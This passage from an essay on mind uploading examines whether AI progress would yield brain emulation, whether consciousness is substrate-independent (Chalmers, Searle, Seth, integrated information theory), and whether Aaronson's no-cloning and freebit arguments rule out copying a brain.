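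### From capable machines to moved minds

The feedback loop does not by itself move a human mind to an artificial substrate. Chalmers argued that emulating a brain would produce an AI. Companies have since built very capable AI by training it mostly on text, without copying anybody's brain, so evidence that the loop is running is not evidence that brain copying works. Singulatarians need AI to lead to brain emulation, and they claim that machines much more capable than today's neuroscientists would work out how to scan a brain in enough detail and turn the scan into a working model.

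That is true only if the problems have solutions. If physics prevents anyone from reading the details that matter, or if the scan destroys them before an instrument can record them, extra intelligence won't recover them.

For the feedback loop to work, thinking also has to be what limits progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mapping and modelling one human brain would take thirty years, twenty of them spent on analysis and ten on running microscopes. Instant analysis would still leave ten years of microscope work. Thorstad's bottleneck objection applies here too, with laboratory equipment as the bottleneck instead of computer chips. Machines might design faster microscopes, but somebody has to build them and prepare the tissue. Somebody also has to record from real neurons to check whether simulated ones behave the same way.

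Machine intelligence would speed up brain scanning only if someone put it to work on the problem. Companies now use their best models to write code and build better models because that work is profitable. Machines that followed human wishes would work on brain scanning if enough people wanted it and paid for it. Machines with their own goals might have no reason to do so, and the feedback loop would then produce successors to humanity without transferring any human minds to artificial substrates.

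The bridging claim is more plausible for modelling than for scanning. Given a complete map of a brain and good recordings to test against, building the model is largely computation, and the mathematical results are encouraging for that kind of work. Getting the map and the recordings is slow physical work, and even a machine with exceptional mathematical ability would have to wait for the microscopy.

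## Whether a mind can run on something other than a brain

If a computer were running a complete working model of somebody's brain, there would be a further question of whether it had a mind. Singulatarians think it would, because they accept substrate independence. The usual argument for substrate independence starts from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes and that in turn causes wincing, distress and a wish for it to stop. The definition doesn't mention neurons, so a creature with a very different physical makeup could be in pain too. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that the same mental state can occur in more than one kind of physical material, though not necessarily in every kind.

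A system's functional organisation includes what goes on inside it. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) specifies this organisation by listing the system's parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. Anything whose physical parts obey those rules has that organisation. Computational functionalism adds that the rules that matter are ones a computer can follow, so running the right program is enough for a mind. Uploading to an ordinary computer requires this stronger version. The neuroscientist Anil Seth points out in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that brains might depend on continuous electric fields or very exact timing, which a digital computer can approximate but generally can't reproduce exactly. A functionalist could therefore still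 doubt that running a program is enough.

Substrate independence also combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that a machine could do whatever a mind does. The other is that the machine would be conscious, meaning that there would be something it is like to be it, as there is for a person and presumably isn't for a stone. A good enough simulation of an ability may count as the ability itself, since a computer that simulates a strong chess player plays strong chess. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have made the claim about abilities hard to dispute over a wide range of work, but they provide no evidence about conscious experience, which is what most people who hope to be uploaded would want to keep.

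### Replacing a brain one piece at a time

The best-known argument that experience would survive began as an imaginary operation. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made it famous in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. An earlier version appeared in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986), which presented the operation as a real and desirable possibility because it would let people keep up with machines that would otherwise overtake them.

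In the Moravec procedure, a proposed way to upload a mind, the patient lies awake with an anaesthetised skull beside an idle computer. A robot surgeon rests a hand fitted with sensors on the exposed brain, measures the activity of the top layer of cells, and sets up a simulation of that layer on the computer. In the passage that The New York Review of Books quotes, the patient then gets a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes override the real cells and the simulation does their work. The patient presses and releases it repeatedly, and should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the cells, whose output no longer has any effect. The surgeon repeats this with each layer until the skull is empty. Strout (1994), in *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, called it a neat idea whose complications "boggle the mind".

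The button in Moravec's story cannot show whether the patient's experience has changed. If the simulation sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the cells would have sent, the patient will report no change whether or not there has been one. Showing that the experience would stay the same takes a further argument, and Chalmers supplied one. It is called the fading qualia argument, after "qualia", the philosophical term for the felt qualities of experience.

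1. Suppose that a silicon brain with exactly your functional organisation has no experience at all. Call it Robot.
2. Imagine a series of brains running from you to Robot, each with a few more chips in place of neurons. Every chip turns the same inputs into the same outputs as the neuron it replaced, so organisation and behaviour stay constant throughout.
3. You are conscious and Robot isn't. Somewhere along the series, experience must either cut out suddenly or fade gradually.
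4. If it cuts out, then swapping one neuron for one chip can turn a whole field of experience on and off. No known fundamental law of nature jumps like that.
5. If it fades, consider Joe, who is halfway along. At a basketball game he exclaims over the bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing a tepid pink. His reasoning is in perfect order, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences and can't find out.
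6. Both outcomes are hard to believe, so the supposition is probably false and Robot is conscious.

This leaves open whether Robot sees blue where you see red. Chalmers tries to exclude that too, with his dancing qualia argument. He divides the series into tenths. Two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably in experience, because ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue. He then imagines installing the silicon circuit that distinguishes those two stages in the earlier brain, as a backup with a switch. Flipping the switch should make the apple on the desk look blue instead of red, and flipping it again should reverse the change. But the person looking at the apple would notice nothing, because the switch doesn't change how the rest of the brain works. Chalmers finds this even less credible than the case of Joe. He adds that the molecules in a living brain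 change all the time, so if such changes could alter experience unnoticed, our own experiences might be switching back and forth now.

Chalmers presented this as a case for plausibility, not proof. The principle he defends is also conditional, and Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that it is consistent with all conscious systems being made of neurons and similar cells, because the laws of nature might not let any other material have the required organisation. In that case Chalmers would be right and uploading would still be impossible.

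John Searle, a leading critic of computational theories of mind, denied that a person's beliefs have to follow the brain's functional organisation. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, a patient whose neurons are being replaced with chips is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say, outside his control, that he sees a red object. Unlike Joe in Chalmers's own thought experiment, he knows what is happening and can't tell anyone. Chalmers replied that the brain has no room for these horrified thoughts, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did when the patient was enjoying the game, and Searle surely didn't mean that the chips were having the thoughts. It is hard to see how to answer this without accepting dualism.

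The philosopher Ned Block rejects the assumption that a rational, attentive person would notice such a change. As Seth reports, Block thinks the argument begs the question, because if experience depends on the substrate, replacing the substrate affects it. Block adds that people's experience can change without their experiencing the change. Psychologists have found that people miss surprisingly large changes in what they are looking at. Chalmers has a partial answer, since his subject is paying full attention to the colour that changes. But all his evidence that rational beings are usually right about their own experience comes from beings with neurons, so someone who doubts that chips can support experience has no reason to assume the same of a person who is half chips.

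The most practical objection is that a chip couldn't do a neuron's job. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that swapping living parts for non-living ones would inevitably change how the brain works and how the person behaves. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes straight through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from damaging chemicals, which ties their signals to their metabolism. Chalmers answers that if silicon can't reproduce the brain's organisation, his principle is unaffected, because it concerns only systems that do. This doesn't help Singulatarians, who need such a system to be built. They can reply instead that an emulation doesn't have to fit into a living brain, and that a program can calculate how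 a simulated gas spreads through simulated tissue. Cao's example means that emulation would need more computing power, perhaps far too much to be practical, but it doesn't show that emulation is impossible.

### Simulating a storm and simulating a sum

Searle's more famous objection applies even to a perfect emulation. He held that brains cause minds through their particular biological powers, and that a program doesn't gain those powers by describing them. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook, without understanding the questions or his answers. The popular version of the objection is that a simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet, so there is no reason to expect a simulated brain to be conscious.

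A comment under *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, a post on LessWrong, gives the standard reply to the storm analogy, which is that a simulated calculator really does add. Simulating something produces the real thing if it consists of computation, as addition does, but rain does not. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is like rain or like addition, so neither analogy settles the question. Seth accepts that a simulation is sure to produce the real thing only if computation is sufficient for it. He also rejects the reply that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person, because it assumes that the simulated person can feel.

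Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to move past competing analogies by defining what a computer would need to share with a brain. They require that the computer's states be real divisions in the machine that affect what it does next, and that interfering with any relevant part have the same effects as interfering with the corresponding part of the brain. A matching description isn't enough, because an ingenious observer could label the changing states of a rock so that they match the steps of any program. A film of a brain fails because nothing in it would have gone differently under different conditions. A stored connectome that nobody runs also fails, as does a giant table listing the right response to every possible history of inputs, even though its behaviour would be perfect.

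From these definitions they prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of causal organisation, any machine with the same organisation has the same consciousness. They admit that the proof is almost immediate and that the argument depends entirely on whether the "if" condition is true. But it lets them fairly ask Searle's side to name the feature that the emulation lacks, instead of pointing out that it is a simulation.

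An approximate version of the argument covers real emulations, which would be inexact. Let ε be the limit on how far the emulation's organisation departs from the brain's, and suppose that experience never changes by more than *L* times the change in organisation. Then the emulation's experience differs from the original's by at most *L*ε. A rough copy will do if *L* is small, but the copy may have to include individual molecules if *L* is very large. Nobody knows the value of *L*, or even what units to use for a difference in experience.

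### Integrated information and ordinary chips

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who founded integrated information theory, starts from what he considers the essential properties of any experience, such as unity, and infers what a physical system must be like to have experiences. He concludes that its parts must affect one another so thoroughly that dividing the system would destroy some of its causal structure. The quantity Φ (phi) measures how much would be destroyed. Φ is zero in a system whose signals run strictly one way, with no loops, so the theory implies that such a system has no experiences.

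Tononi and Christof Koch concluded in *Consciousness* (2014) that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that this is because each transistor's next state depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine, whatever program is running. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues compared two small systems of on-off units, one of which was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other. The systems were identical in function but, by the theory's measures, differed in experience, whatever function the simulated system performed.

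Integrated information theory still allows for consciousness in silicon, though. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain whose causal structure closely resembled a natural one would be conscious just as we are. The theory therefore separates the usual picture of replacement, in which chips are wired together like neurons, from Moravec's operation, which ends with a program on a separate computer. Chalmers thought experience would survive a change from the first to the second. He imagined replacing the chips with tiny clerks, who take over one another's tasks until one clerk does everything with the help of written records. Defenders of integrated information theory deny that experience would survive this reorganisation, so they must accept that it fades or cuts out along the way while the person goes on talking normally.

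One reply concerns how to divide a computer into parts. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) recounts that Chalmers has asked why an ordinary computer would count as unconscious under a theory that requires searching every subsystem and level of description for the highest Φ. Kanai and Ma object that treating the transistors as the basic units is itself a choice made by an outside observer. They also question the theory's exclusion rule, under which a system can be conscious at only one level of detail, though they don't claim to have refuted it. Without that rule, a simulated brain might have experiences at its own coarse level, whatever is true of the hardware.

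No experiment on an emulation's behaviour could confirm what the theory implies about it, though this doesn't make the theory false. A network without loops can produce any input-output behaviour that a network with loops can, so on this theory an unconscious system could pass every behavioural test that a conscious one passes.

### Seth's case for living matter

Searle called his own position biological naturalism. Seth uses the term for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He allows that life might be possible without carbon.

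Part of his argument is that brains probably don't separate software from hardware as computers do. Engineers build computers this way so that the same program gives the same result on any machine, but this requires constant error correction, which uses energy. Brains run on very little energy, so whatever they compute may be inseparable from the tissue that computes it.

Seth's positive argument starts from the theory of perception he favours, in which the brain continually guesses at the causes of its sensory signals and corrects wrong guesses. Some of those signals come from inside the body, where the guessing serves mainly to keep things like blood pressure within survivable limits. On this theory, emotions and moods are how this regulation feels. The regulation extends to individual cells, which keep rebuilding their own parts and boundaries. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production.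 A car factory, by contrast, doesn't build itself. Seth sees no level in a living brain at which the program ends and the machinery begins, so he doubts that anyone could separate the two.

This is a plausible account of why human experience is so concerned with staying alive. It gives much weaker support to the claim that only living things have experience. Hearts also exist to keep organisms alive, and surgeons implant mechanical ones. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, uses hybrids of evolved and engineered material to argue that convincing limits on the possible substrates are very unlikely. Seth writes that his case may be "wrong altogether".

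His critics press him to choose between two readings. On the first, living matter lets a brain do something that chips can't. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, accept this reading as science if its defenders show both that chips can't do it and that it matters for consciousness. So far nobody has shown both for the same feature. Experiments link consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their branches, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't do the same. Chaos is another candidate, since a digital model of a chaotic system soon drifts from the original, but a climate model still captures how hurricanes form and move even though it can't follow the weather day by day. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, adds that anyone who accepts this reading and thinks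 frogs are conscious has to claim that ordinary computers will never match the abilities of a frog.

Perhaps chips could do everything a brain does and still lack consciousness. Schwitzgebel finds this odd, because consciousness would then make no difference to anything an animal can do. He also argues that intelligent aliens have plausibly evolved in many substrates, and that it would be a strange coincidence if ours were one of the few that supported consciousness. This is evidence against the view that consciousness requires carbon, but much weaker evidence against Seth's suggestion that it depends on life, because aliens that evolved are presumably alive.

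### The idealist argument

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, a position paper at a leading machine-learning conference, call mind uploading "incoherent". They reject the assumption that matter comes first and produces experience. Their view, biological idealism, is that reality is a single experiential field and that physical objects are how it appears from the outside. They compare most of this field to ripples on an ocean, and a conscious subject to a whirlpool, a pattern that keeps itself distinct from the water around it. They argue that in a world where everything decays, only autopoiesis, or self-production, can maintain such a boundary. They conclude that computers, which don't produce themselves, contain no subject, and that a copied program would describe a mind without being one.

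They prefer idealism because nobody has explained how matter could produce experience, which is a real difficulty for materialism. But one can accept idealism and still reject the rest of their argument. A whirlpool doesn't make its own water, so it wouldn't count as self-producing either by the strict standard they apply to machines. They also say that their criterion is neutral about substrate in principle and that current machines happen to fail it. If so, uploading into a machine that did produce itself would be difficult, perhaps absurdly so, but not incoherent.

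Their definition of consciousness causes more trouble. They define it as the ongoing process of being a living subject, which is present even in dreamless sleep. If a machine had felt experience without that process, they say, we would need "a different word for it, not consciousness". But someone deciding whether to be uploaded wants to know whether anything will be felt afterwards, and the word for it matters little.

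### What could count as evidence

An emulation of you would insist that it was conscious, because it would reproduce the steps in your brain that lead you to insist that you are. It would do this whether functionalism or one of its rivals were true, so we can't use its claim to decide between them. Chalmers noticed the same problem with his switch experiment. One could perform it, but everybody already knows that the subject will report seeing a constant red.

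An emulation's report that it has experiences would be some evidence that it does. A chatbot trained on human writing has learned how people talk about their feelings, which explains its claims without assuming it has any feelings. An emulation, however, would make its claims for the same internal reasons as the original person. If experience helps to cause what people say about it, then something in the emulation plays that causal role too. A sceptic has to hold either that this something isn't experience, or that experience doesn't help to cause what people say about it.

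Klatzmann and Doerig describe a blind patient who saw simple shapes of light when researchers stimulated electrodes in the visual part of his brain. The researchers knew this because he told them. If substrate matters in a way that never affects behaviour, no experiment could show whether such reports became false as implants took over more of the brain's work. Klatzmann and Doerig conclude that the idea is scientifically inert. This gives its opponents little support, because reports that can't reveal the loss of experience can't prove its presence either. Accepting them is a sensible working rule of the science rather than an experimental result.

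Many researchers look inside the machine instead. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories. Global workspace theory, for example, ties consciousness to a mechanism that selects some information and makes it available throughout the brain, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that conventional computers can apparently do this. Schwitzgebel's book *AI and Consciousness* quotes the team's conclusion that there are "no obvious technological barriers" to conscious AI on a wide range of mainstream views. But as Seth observes, the team considered only theories that fit computational functionalism, and said so. A faithful emulation would meet the indicators almost automatically because it would have copied the relevant mechanisms. If programs can be conscious, the indicators can help decide which ones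 are, but whether programs can be conscious is the question at issue.

Some findings could still change how plausible each view is. Researchers can compare what changes in human brains between seen and unseen images, or between dreaming and dreamless sleep. If some chemical process tracked consciousness better than any pattern of signals did, and nobody could reproduce its effects in a machine, that would support Seth's view. Seth also describes a measurable property called causal closure. A level of description has it when adding finer detail wouldn't improve control over what happens at that level. Engineers design computers so that software has it. If patterns of neural firing also had it, the chemistry underneath would matter only because it produces the firing, and emulation would look much more promising. If they didn't, a faithful emulation would have to include the chemistry. Neither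 result would prove anything about experience, but either one, combined with repeated success or failure in replacing parts of the brain, could make one view considerably easier to defend than the other.

### If the premise is false

Machines could surpass people even if no computer ever felt anything. Good's loop needs machines that are better at designing machines, but they don't have to be conscious. Bekkers and Ciaunica, who put the probability of conscious AI at about zero, don't predict whether a singularity will come. They think a superintelligence without feelings would be more dangerous because it would share no vulnerability with us.

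If consciousness requires a biological brain, uploading would fail, and questioning the emulations would not reveal the failure. Each would behave like the person who was uploaded, recall the same childhood and say the procedure had worked, but would experience nothing. This would also disappoint successionists who want heirs with experiences. A separate problem is that even a conscious emulation might be a new person.

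The premise could also be false for ordinary computers but true for some other machine, and the rival views disagree about what that machine would be.

| View | A faithful emulation on ordinary chips | What might work instead |
|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | Conscious | Nothing else needed |
| Integrated information theory | Next to no experience | Hardware with a brain's physical causal structure |
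| Searle's view | An unconscious simulation | A machine with the brain's own causal powers |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Probably not conscious | A machine that is in some sense alive |
| Biological idealism | Not conscious | At most, a machine that produces and maintains itself |

A Singulatarian who came to accept integrated information theory would therefore have to change the hardware but could keep most of the plan. One who accepted Seth's view would have to give up far more of it, because the new substrate would have to be a kind of living thing, with a metabolism to maintain and presumably a death to avoid. Escaping those was much of the reason for leaving biology.

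## Whether physics allows a mind to be copied

Even if chips can support a mind, putting yours on them would require first getting the right details out of your brain. Today's scanners are far too crude for that, but scanners improve. Aaronson asked whether the laws of physics allow any instrument, however advanced, to do it.

Aaronson thinks that people who laugh at Singulatarians are the ones making the bold claim. He calls Singulatarians the "scientific conservatives" because they only follow the standard picture of the brain to its conclusion, and he thinks anyone who calls uploading a fantasy ought to be able to name the obstacle. He takes this principle from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a technology is possible unless something in physics or logic prevents it. Aaronson had seen some sceptics in his own field ignore the principle. They were sure that quantum computers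 could never work and just as sure that quantum mechanics needed no revision, and they didn't find the conflict interesting.

Practical difficulties aren't enough to show that a mind can't be copied, since Singulatarians can always imagine better technology, such as a swarm of tiny robots that inspects every synapse. Only a law of nature would rule out every machine that anyone could build. Aaronson thinks the argument might therefore need quantum mechanics, though one online commenter considered that overkill because brains are hard to predict for so many ordinary reasons.

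Aaronson asks whether a machine could copy everything in a particular brain that affects behaviour, leave the person unharmed, and then predict that person as well as physicists predict the decay of a radioactive atom. Physicists cannot tell when a given atom will decay, but they know the odds precisely, and the machine would likewise give the right odds for each of the person's choices. He treats copying and prediction together because he sees no testable difference between a perfect predictor of a person and a copy of that person. He would like the answer to be no, because duplicates of people raise puzzles he finds intolerable, but he admits that this is not evidence about physics.

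### The no-cloning theorem

In *The No-Cloning Theorem and the Human Condition*, Aaronson recalls wondering as a small boy whether his father's fax machine sent the paper itself down the wire. A fax machine sends only the information, so the sender keeps the original, but this isn't possible when sending quantum information.

The simplest quantum system is a qubit. Physicists write its state as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the squared sizes of α and β give the probabilities of measuring 0 and 1. A measurement returns 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information, so nobody can learn α and β from one qubit. Duplicating an unknown state without measuring it is also impossible, by the no-cloning theorem.

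The proof relies on two facts about the overlap of two states, a number *s* that is 1 if the states are the same and 0 if some measurement can always tell them apart. First, when systems are considered together, their overlaps multiply. Second, the overlap between two possible states of an isolated system stays the same whatever happens inside it.

Suppose, then, that one machine can copy two different states with overlap *s*. It starts with the original and a blank, and the blank is the same in both cases, so the overlap at the start is *s* × 1. It ends with two copies of one state or two copies of the other, so the overlap at the end is *s* × *s*. These must be equal:

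*s* = *s*<sup>2</sup>, so *s*(1 − *s*) = 0, so *s* = 0 or *s* = 1.

One machine can therefore copy only states that are identical or perfectly distinguishable. A photon polarised vertically and another polarised at 45 degrees have an overlap of about 0.71. Copying would reduce this to 0.5 and make the two cases easier to tell apart, which no isolated process can do. Letting the machine finish in a different state for each photon doesn't help, because that multiplies the final overlap by another number no greater than 1.

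The no-cloning theorem doesn't prevent copying the letters on a fax or the bits on a hard disc, because their possible states are perfectly distinguishable. Someone who knows how a quantum state was prepared can also prepare another. Unknown states can be copied only roughly. The best machine for duplicating an unknown qubit makes two copies, each of which would pass a test for being the original state five times out of six. If a hundred qubits were copied separately this way, the chance that a full set of copies would pass is about one in 80 million.

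Physicists can also move an unknown state by quantum teleportation. The sender and receiver share entangled particles in advance. The sender then makes a measurement and transmits the result as ordinary bits, which the receiver uses to recreate the state. The measurement destroys the original, so there is never a second copy. Aaronson has no objection to travelling this way, and in the LessWrong discussion *Scott Aaronson on free will* (2013) he called it hardly more perplexing than boarding a plane in Newark and getting off in Los Angeles.

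If a mind depends on unknown quantum states, it can move only to another quantum system, so teleportation couldn't put it in an ordinary computer. A scan that turned an unknown quantum state into a file would let anyone with the file prepare as many copies of the state as they liked, which the no-cloning theorem rules out. This is true even if the scan destroys the brain.

### From the early universe to a decision

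The Singulatarian position is weakest on whether a mind can be copied. Aaronson asks whether the brain has a "clean digital abstraction layer". A laptop has one because its transistors are either on or off, and the quantum events inside them don't affect the program. A brain would have one if its neurons and synapses held everything relevant to memory and thought, if a digital computation could model them accurately, and if the quantum events underneath affected them only as random noise with known probabilities. In that case, physics would allow people to copy a brain, and Singulatarians would be right.

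The alternative Aaronson suggests is only that the brain may be sensitive to tiny quantum events that begin outside it. This doesn't require the brain to be a quantum computer, and he doesn't believe it is one. Delicate quantum states would last almost no time in such a hot, wet place. Quantum computers are good at tasks like factoring large numbers, which people do badly and which didn't help early humans survive. And a conscious quantum computer would be just as mysterious as a conscious ordinary one.

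The events must have what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, which means that their probabilities are unknown. For example, people cannot agree on the odds that humans will contact an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years, whereas everyone would give even odds that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now. Aaronson needs Knightian uncertainty because ordinary quantum randomness has exact probabilities. If the brain's noise were like radioactive decay, a copy could use a random number generator with the same odds and would be just as predictable as the original.

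Aaronson calls a qubit a "freebit" if even the most complete possible physical description would leave this kind of uncertainty about its state. Most qubits don't qualify, because measuring something in their past could have removed the uncertainty. For example, a beam of photons might have a slight polarisation bias that drifts for no apparent reason. If the drift comes from a laser in the next room, someone could have measured the laser earlier without disturbing it and worked out the photons' states. Aaronson calls an object like the laser a "past macroscopic determinant". A freebit can't have one, so its history must trace back to the initial state of the universe without passing through anything an observer could have measured without disturbing it.

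The obvious candidates are photons of the cosmic microwave background, which were emitted about 380,000 years after the Big Bang and have mostly travelled undisturbed since. Aaronson himself raises two problems with them. The hot gas that emitted the light may count as a determinant, and a person shielded from the radiation in a deep mine would apparently become predictable until they came up again. He concludes that these photons can be at most part of the explanation.

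Once a freebit reaches the brain, chaos has to amplify its effect. An electron absorbs the photon carrying the freebit and slightly shifts a few molecules near a sodium-ion channel, one of the pores that control whether a neuron fires. The channel opens when it would otherwise have stayed shut, the neuron fires, other neurons follow, and the person takes the job in another city. Neuroscientists model these channels as random, but Christof Koch told the philosopher Mark Balaguer that nobody yet knows how much of the randomness comes from quantum events and how much from ordinary heat.

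Aaronson also makes a stranger proposal, which concerns freedom more than copying. Because the equations of physics work equally well in both directions of time, he suggests that we may regard today's decision as fixing the freebit's earlier state, rather than the reverse. To avoid paradoxes, he allows this only for facts that nobody could have learned without risking a disturbance and that cause nothing else. The argument about copying needs only the unknown states and their effects on the brain, so one can keep it and reject this proposal.

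### What would refute it

Aaronson is himself sceptical of the freebit picture, and says that few things would please him more than a discovery that ruled it out. Any of these would do it, or come close:

- Psychologists learn to predict people as accurately as astronomers predict comets.
- Physicists find a simple description of the universe's initial state, and can calculate our future from it.
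- The brain takes too long to amplify a quantum event. Ten seconds would be fine, but after a year the link to any particular decision would be absurd.
- The event also changes other things that a predictor could measure harmlessly, so that nobody needs to touch the brain or the photon.
- Every quantum state that matters to the brain turns out to have a past macroscopic determinant.

Prediction experiments are nowhere near the first of these. Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict, at least four seconds in advance, which of two buttons a person would press, and were right about 60 per cent of the time. Aaronson wrote a crude program that used only a user's earlier choices to guess whether they would next type G or H, and it was right about 70 per cent of the time. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought Aaronson had dismissed the scans too quickly, because they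 show that coarse data, far above the quantum level, carry information about a choice. They do, but 60 per cent accuracy leaves plenty of room for other influences.

It is harder to explain why brains should differ from the weather, which is also chaotic. A butterfly might change whether a storm hits Shanghai on a given day next year, but it would hardly change the *probability* of the storm, because it is one disturbance among millions. Aaronson replies that a neuron fires only if its inputs pass a threshold, so a few molecules could tip one that was already at the edge, and the resulting decision could change the rest of somebody's life. This is plausible for close decisions. But heat also jostles every neuron all the time, and nobody has measured whether it swamps the effect of the freebits. If it does, a predictor who ignored the freebits would still get the odds right.

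The physicist Victor Stenger objected to tracing freebits back to the Big Bang, arguing that it was so hot that its state must have been essentially random, with no interesting information in it. Aaronson answers that the early universe must have been highly ordered in some respect, because disorder has been increasing ever since, and that the order probably lay in gravitational details that nobody yet understands. His answer leaves open the possibility of freebits but gives no reason to think they exist.

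Quantum mechanics seems to allow an experiment, called Wigner's friend, in which one observer puts another into a combination of two mental states and then checks the combination by measurement. Freebits can't account for choices in both states at once, so Aaronson accepts that the subject would have no freedom while the experiment lasted, and perhaps no experience. He finds this less crazy than it sounds, because the experimenter would probably have to upload the subject to a computer first.

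### How exact a copy has to be

The most natural objection is that a copy needn't be perfect. One participant in the LessWrong discussion wrote, "I'm not a perfect copy of myself from one moment to the next". Brains are noisy, and people keep their identity through a fever or a bump on the head, so a copy that introduced smaller changes than these ought to be good enough.

Under the uncertainty principle, locating an object of mass *m* to within Δ*x* disturbs its speed by at least ħ/(2*m*Δ*x*), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A large protein weighs about 1.7 × 10<sup>−22</sup> kilograms, so locating it to within a nanometre disturbs its speed by at least 0.3 millimetres a second. Body heat already moves it at about 5 metres a second, roughly 16,000 times as fast. For a single sodium ion located to within a tenth of a nanometre, the minimum disturbance is about 14 metres a second,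 compared with a thermal speed of more than 300. So the uncertainty principle doesn't stop an ideal scanner from mapping every protein in a brain while disturbing them far less than body heat does.

Such a map would miss the exact quantum state, and chaos would soon make the copy's brain activity differ from the original's. But the original's activity would also have been different if a few molecules had collided in a different order. The question is whether the missing details matter or are just noise.

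Aaronson considers a version of this the most serious objection to his picture. In this version, a computer program converses like a human and breaks ties between equally good options by consulting a gerbil, whose scurrying in a box supplies Knightian uncertainty. By Aaronson's standard, the program is free while the gerbil is connected. If someone swaps the gerbil for a random number generator, the program stops being free, although it reasons exactly as before. The gerbil works like a magic amulet, and it is hard to see why the same uncertainty should matter more when it comes from noise in the brain's synapses.

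Aaronson replies that the gerbil can be cleanly separated from the program, but the noise in a brain might not be separable in this way. Robots could record the brain's synapses, then smaller and smaller features, without anyone knowing whether they had recorded enough. Eventually they would reach features that were partly quantum, and measuring these would change them. Aaronson admits that this argument isn't conclusive, because the finest detail that matters to thinking may be many orders of magnitude larger than the scale at which the no-cloning theorem applies. If so, the robots would finish the job well before they reached that scale.

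The gap almost certainly exists for memories. You can recall your first school many times over fifty years, so the brain must read that record repeatedly without destroying it. An unknown quantum state wouldn't survive repeated reading. Whatever stores the memory must therefore behave like ordinary information, so a good enough scanner could in principle read it too. The same goes for skills, habits and most of what people mean by character. Aaronson accepts that the brain stores information in an ordinary, non-quantum way, and that freebits needn't help explain how it is organised. Freebits might still determine how somebody's next close decision turns out.

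Aaronson made a similar concession in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk from February 2024. He said we "all but know" that neurons and axons are the right level of description for cognition, but suggested that personal identity, and conceivably consciousness and free will, might depend on the apparent noise. His claim is now much narrower than denying that a mind could be copied. On this view, a copy could think like you and remember your life, but he doubts that it would be you. He had already allowed in 2013 that a digital "mockup" might fool a person's closest friends for decades.

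His argument for the doubt starts with readers who believe that a digital double, functionally indistinguishable from them, would still not be them. If the difference is physical, he says, it must lie in details that don't affect function, such as microscopic ones. That is correct, but it gives no reason to believe the difference exists. Someone who is content for their memories and character to continue can ignore such details.

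Aaronson also did not fully answer the participant who pointed out that people change from moment to moment. He replied that change over time never produces two of you at once, and that the difficulties he sees arise only when the original and the copy can meet. His reply explains why duplicates are more puzzling than ageing, but not why a copy must match you more closely than you match the person you were a second ago.

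### Copyable minds in any case

Wei Dai, another participant in that discussion, argued that the puzzles about duplicates would remain even if brains couldn't be copied, because people could still build copyable minds. A simulated embryo with Aaronson's genes, raised inside the computer and given an education like his, would worry about the same puzzles and couldn't escape them by saying that nobody could copy it. Dai concluded that the puzzles must have some other solution and shouldn't lead Aaronson to suspect that he is uncopyable.

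Aaronson replied that there might be nothing it is like to be the simulated child, or nothing that we could understand. One could run its program backwards, in encrypted form, or with pen and paper, and he had no idea what any of that would feel like. He didn't think a mind could learn by introspection whether it was copyable, and he recommended studying the noise in ion channels instead. Dai has the stronger argument about motive, since the puzzles will need solving for any minds that do run on computers. But whatever led Aaronson to ask, it remains an open question whether physics allows biological brains to be copied.

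Others object to the link with freedom. A participant in the same discussion argued that someone who learns that a berry is poisonous wants to be completely certain not to eat it, and that being predictable in this way doesn't make them less free. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, found it odd to connect what makes humans special with being unclonable and unpredictable.

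Aaronson hasn't given up the idea. In *Guess I’m A Rationalist Now* (2025), he describes a heated argument about it with the bloggers Scott Alexander and Joe Carlsmith at a conference in Berkeley, and calls it probably his biggest disagreement with that community. He now says that the contrast between living things, which nobody can rewind, and programs, which anybody can, "might be a clue to a deeper layer of the world". The post contains no new evidence from physics or neuroscience. He has also extended the idea to AI. In the 2024 talk, he proposed teaching AI systems to protect and defer to minds that nobody can back up, because such minds get only one chance.

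### Two stronger claims

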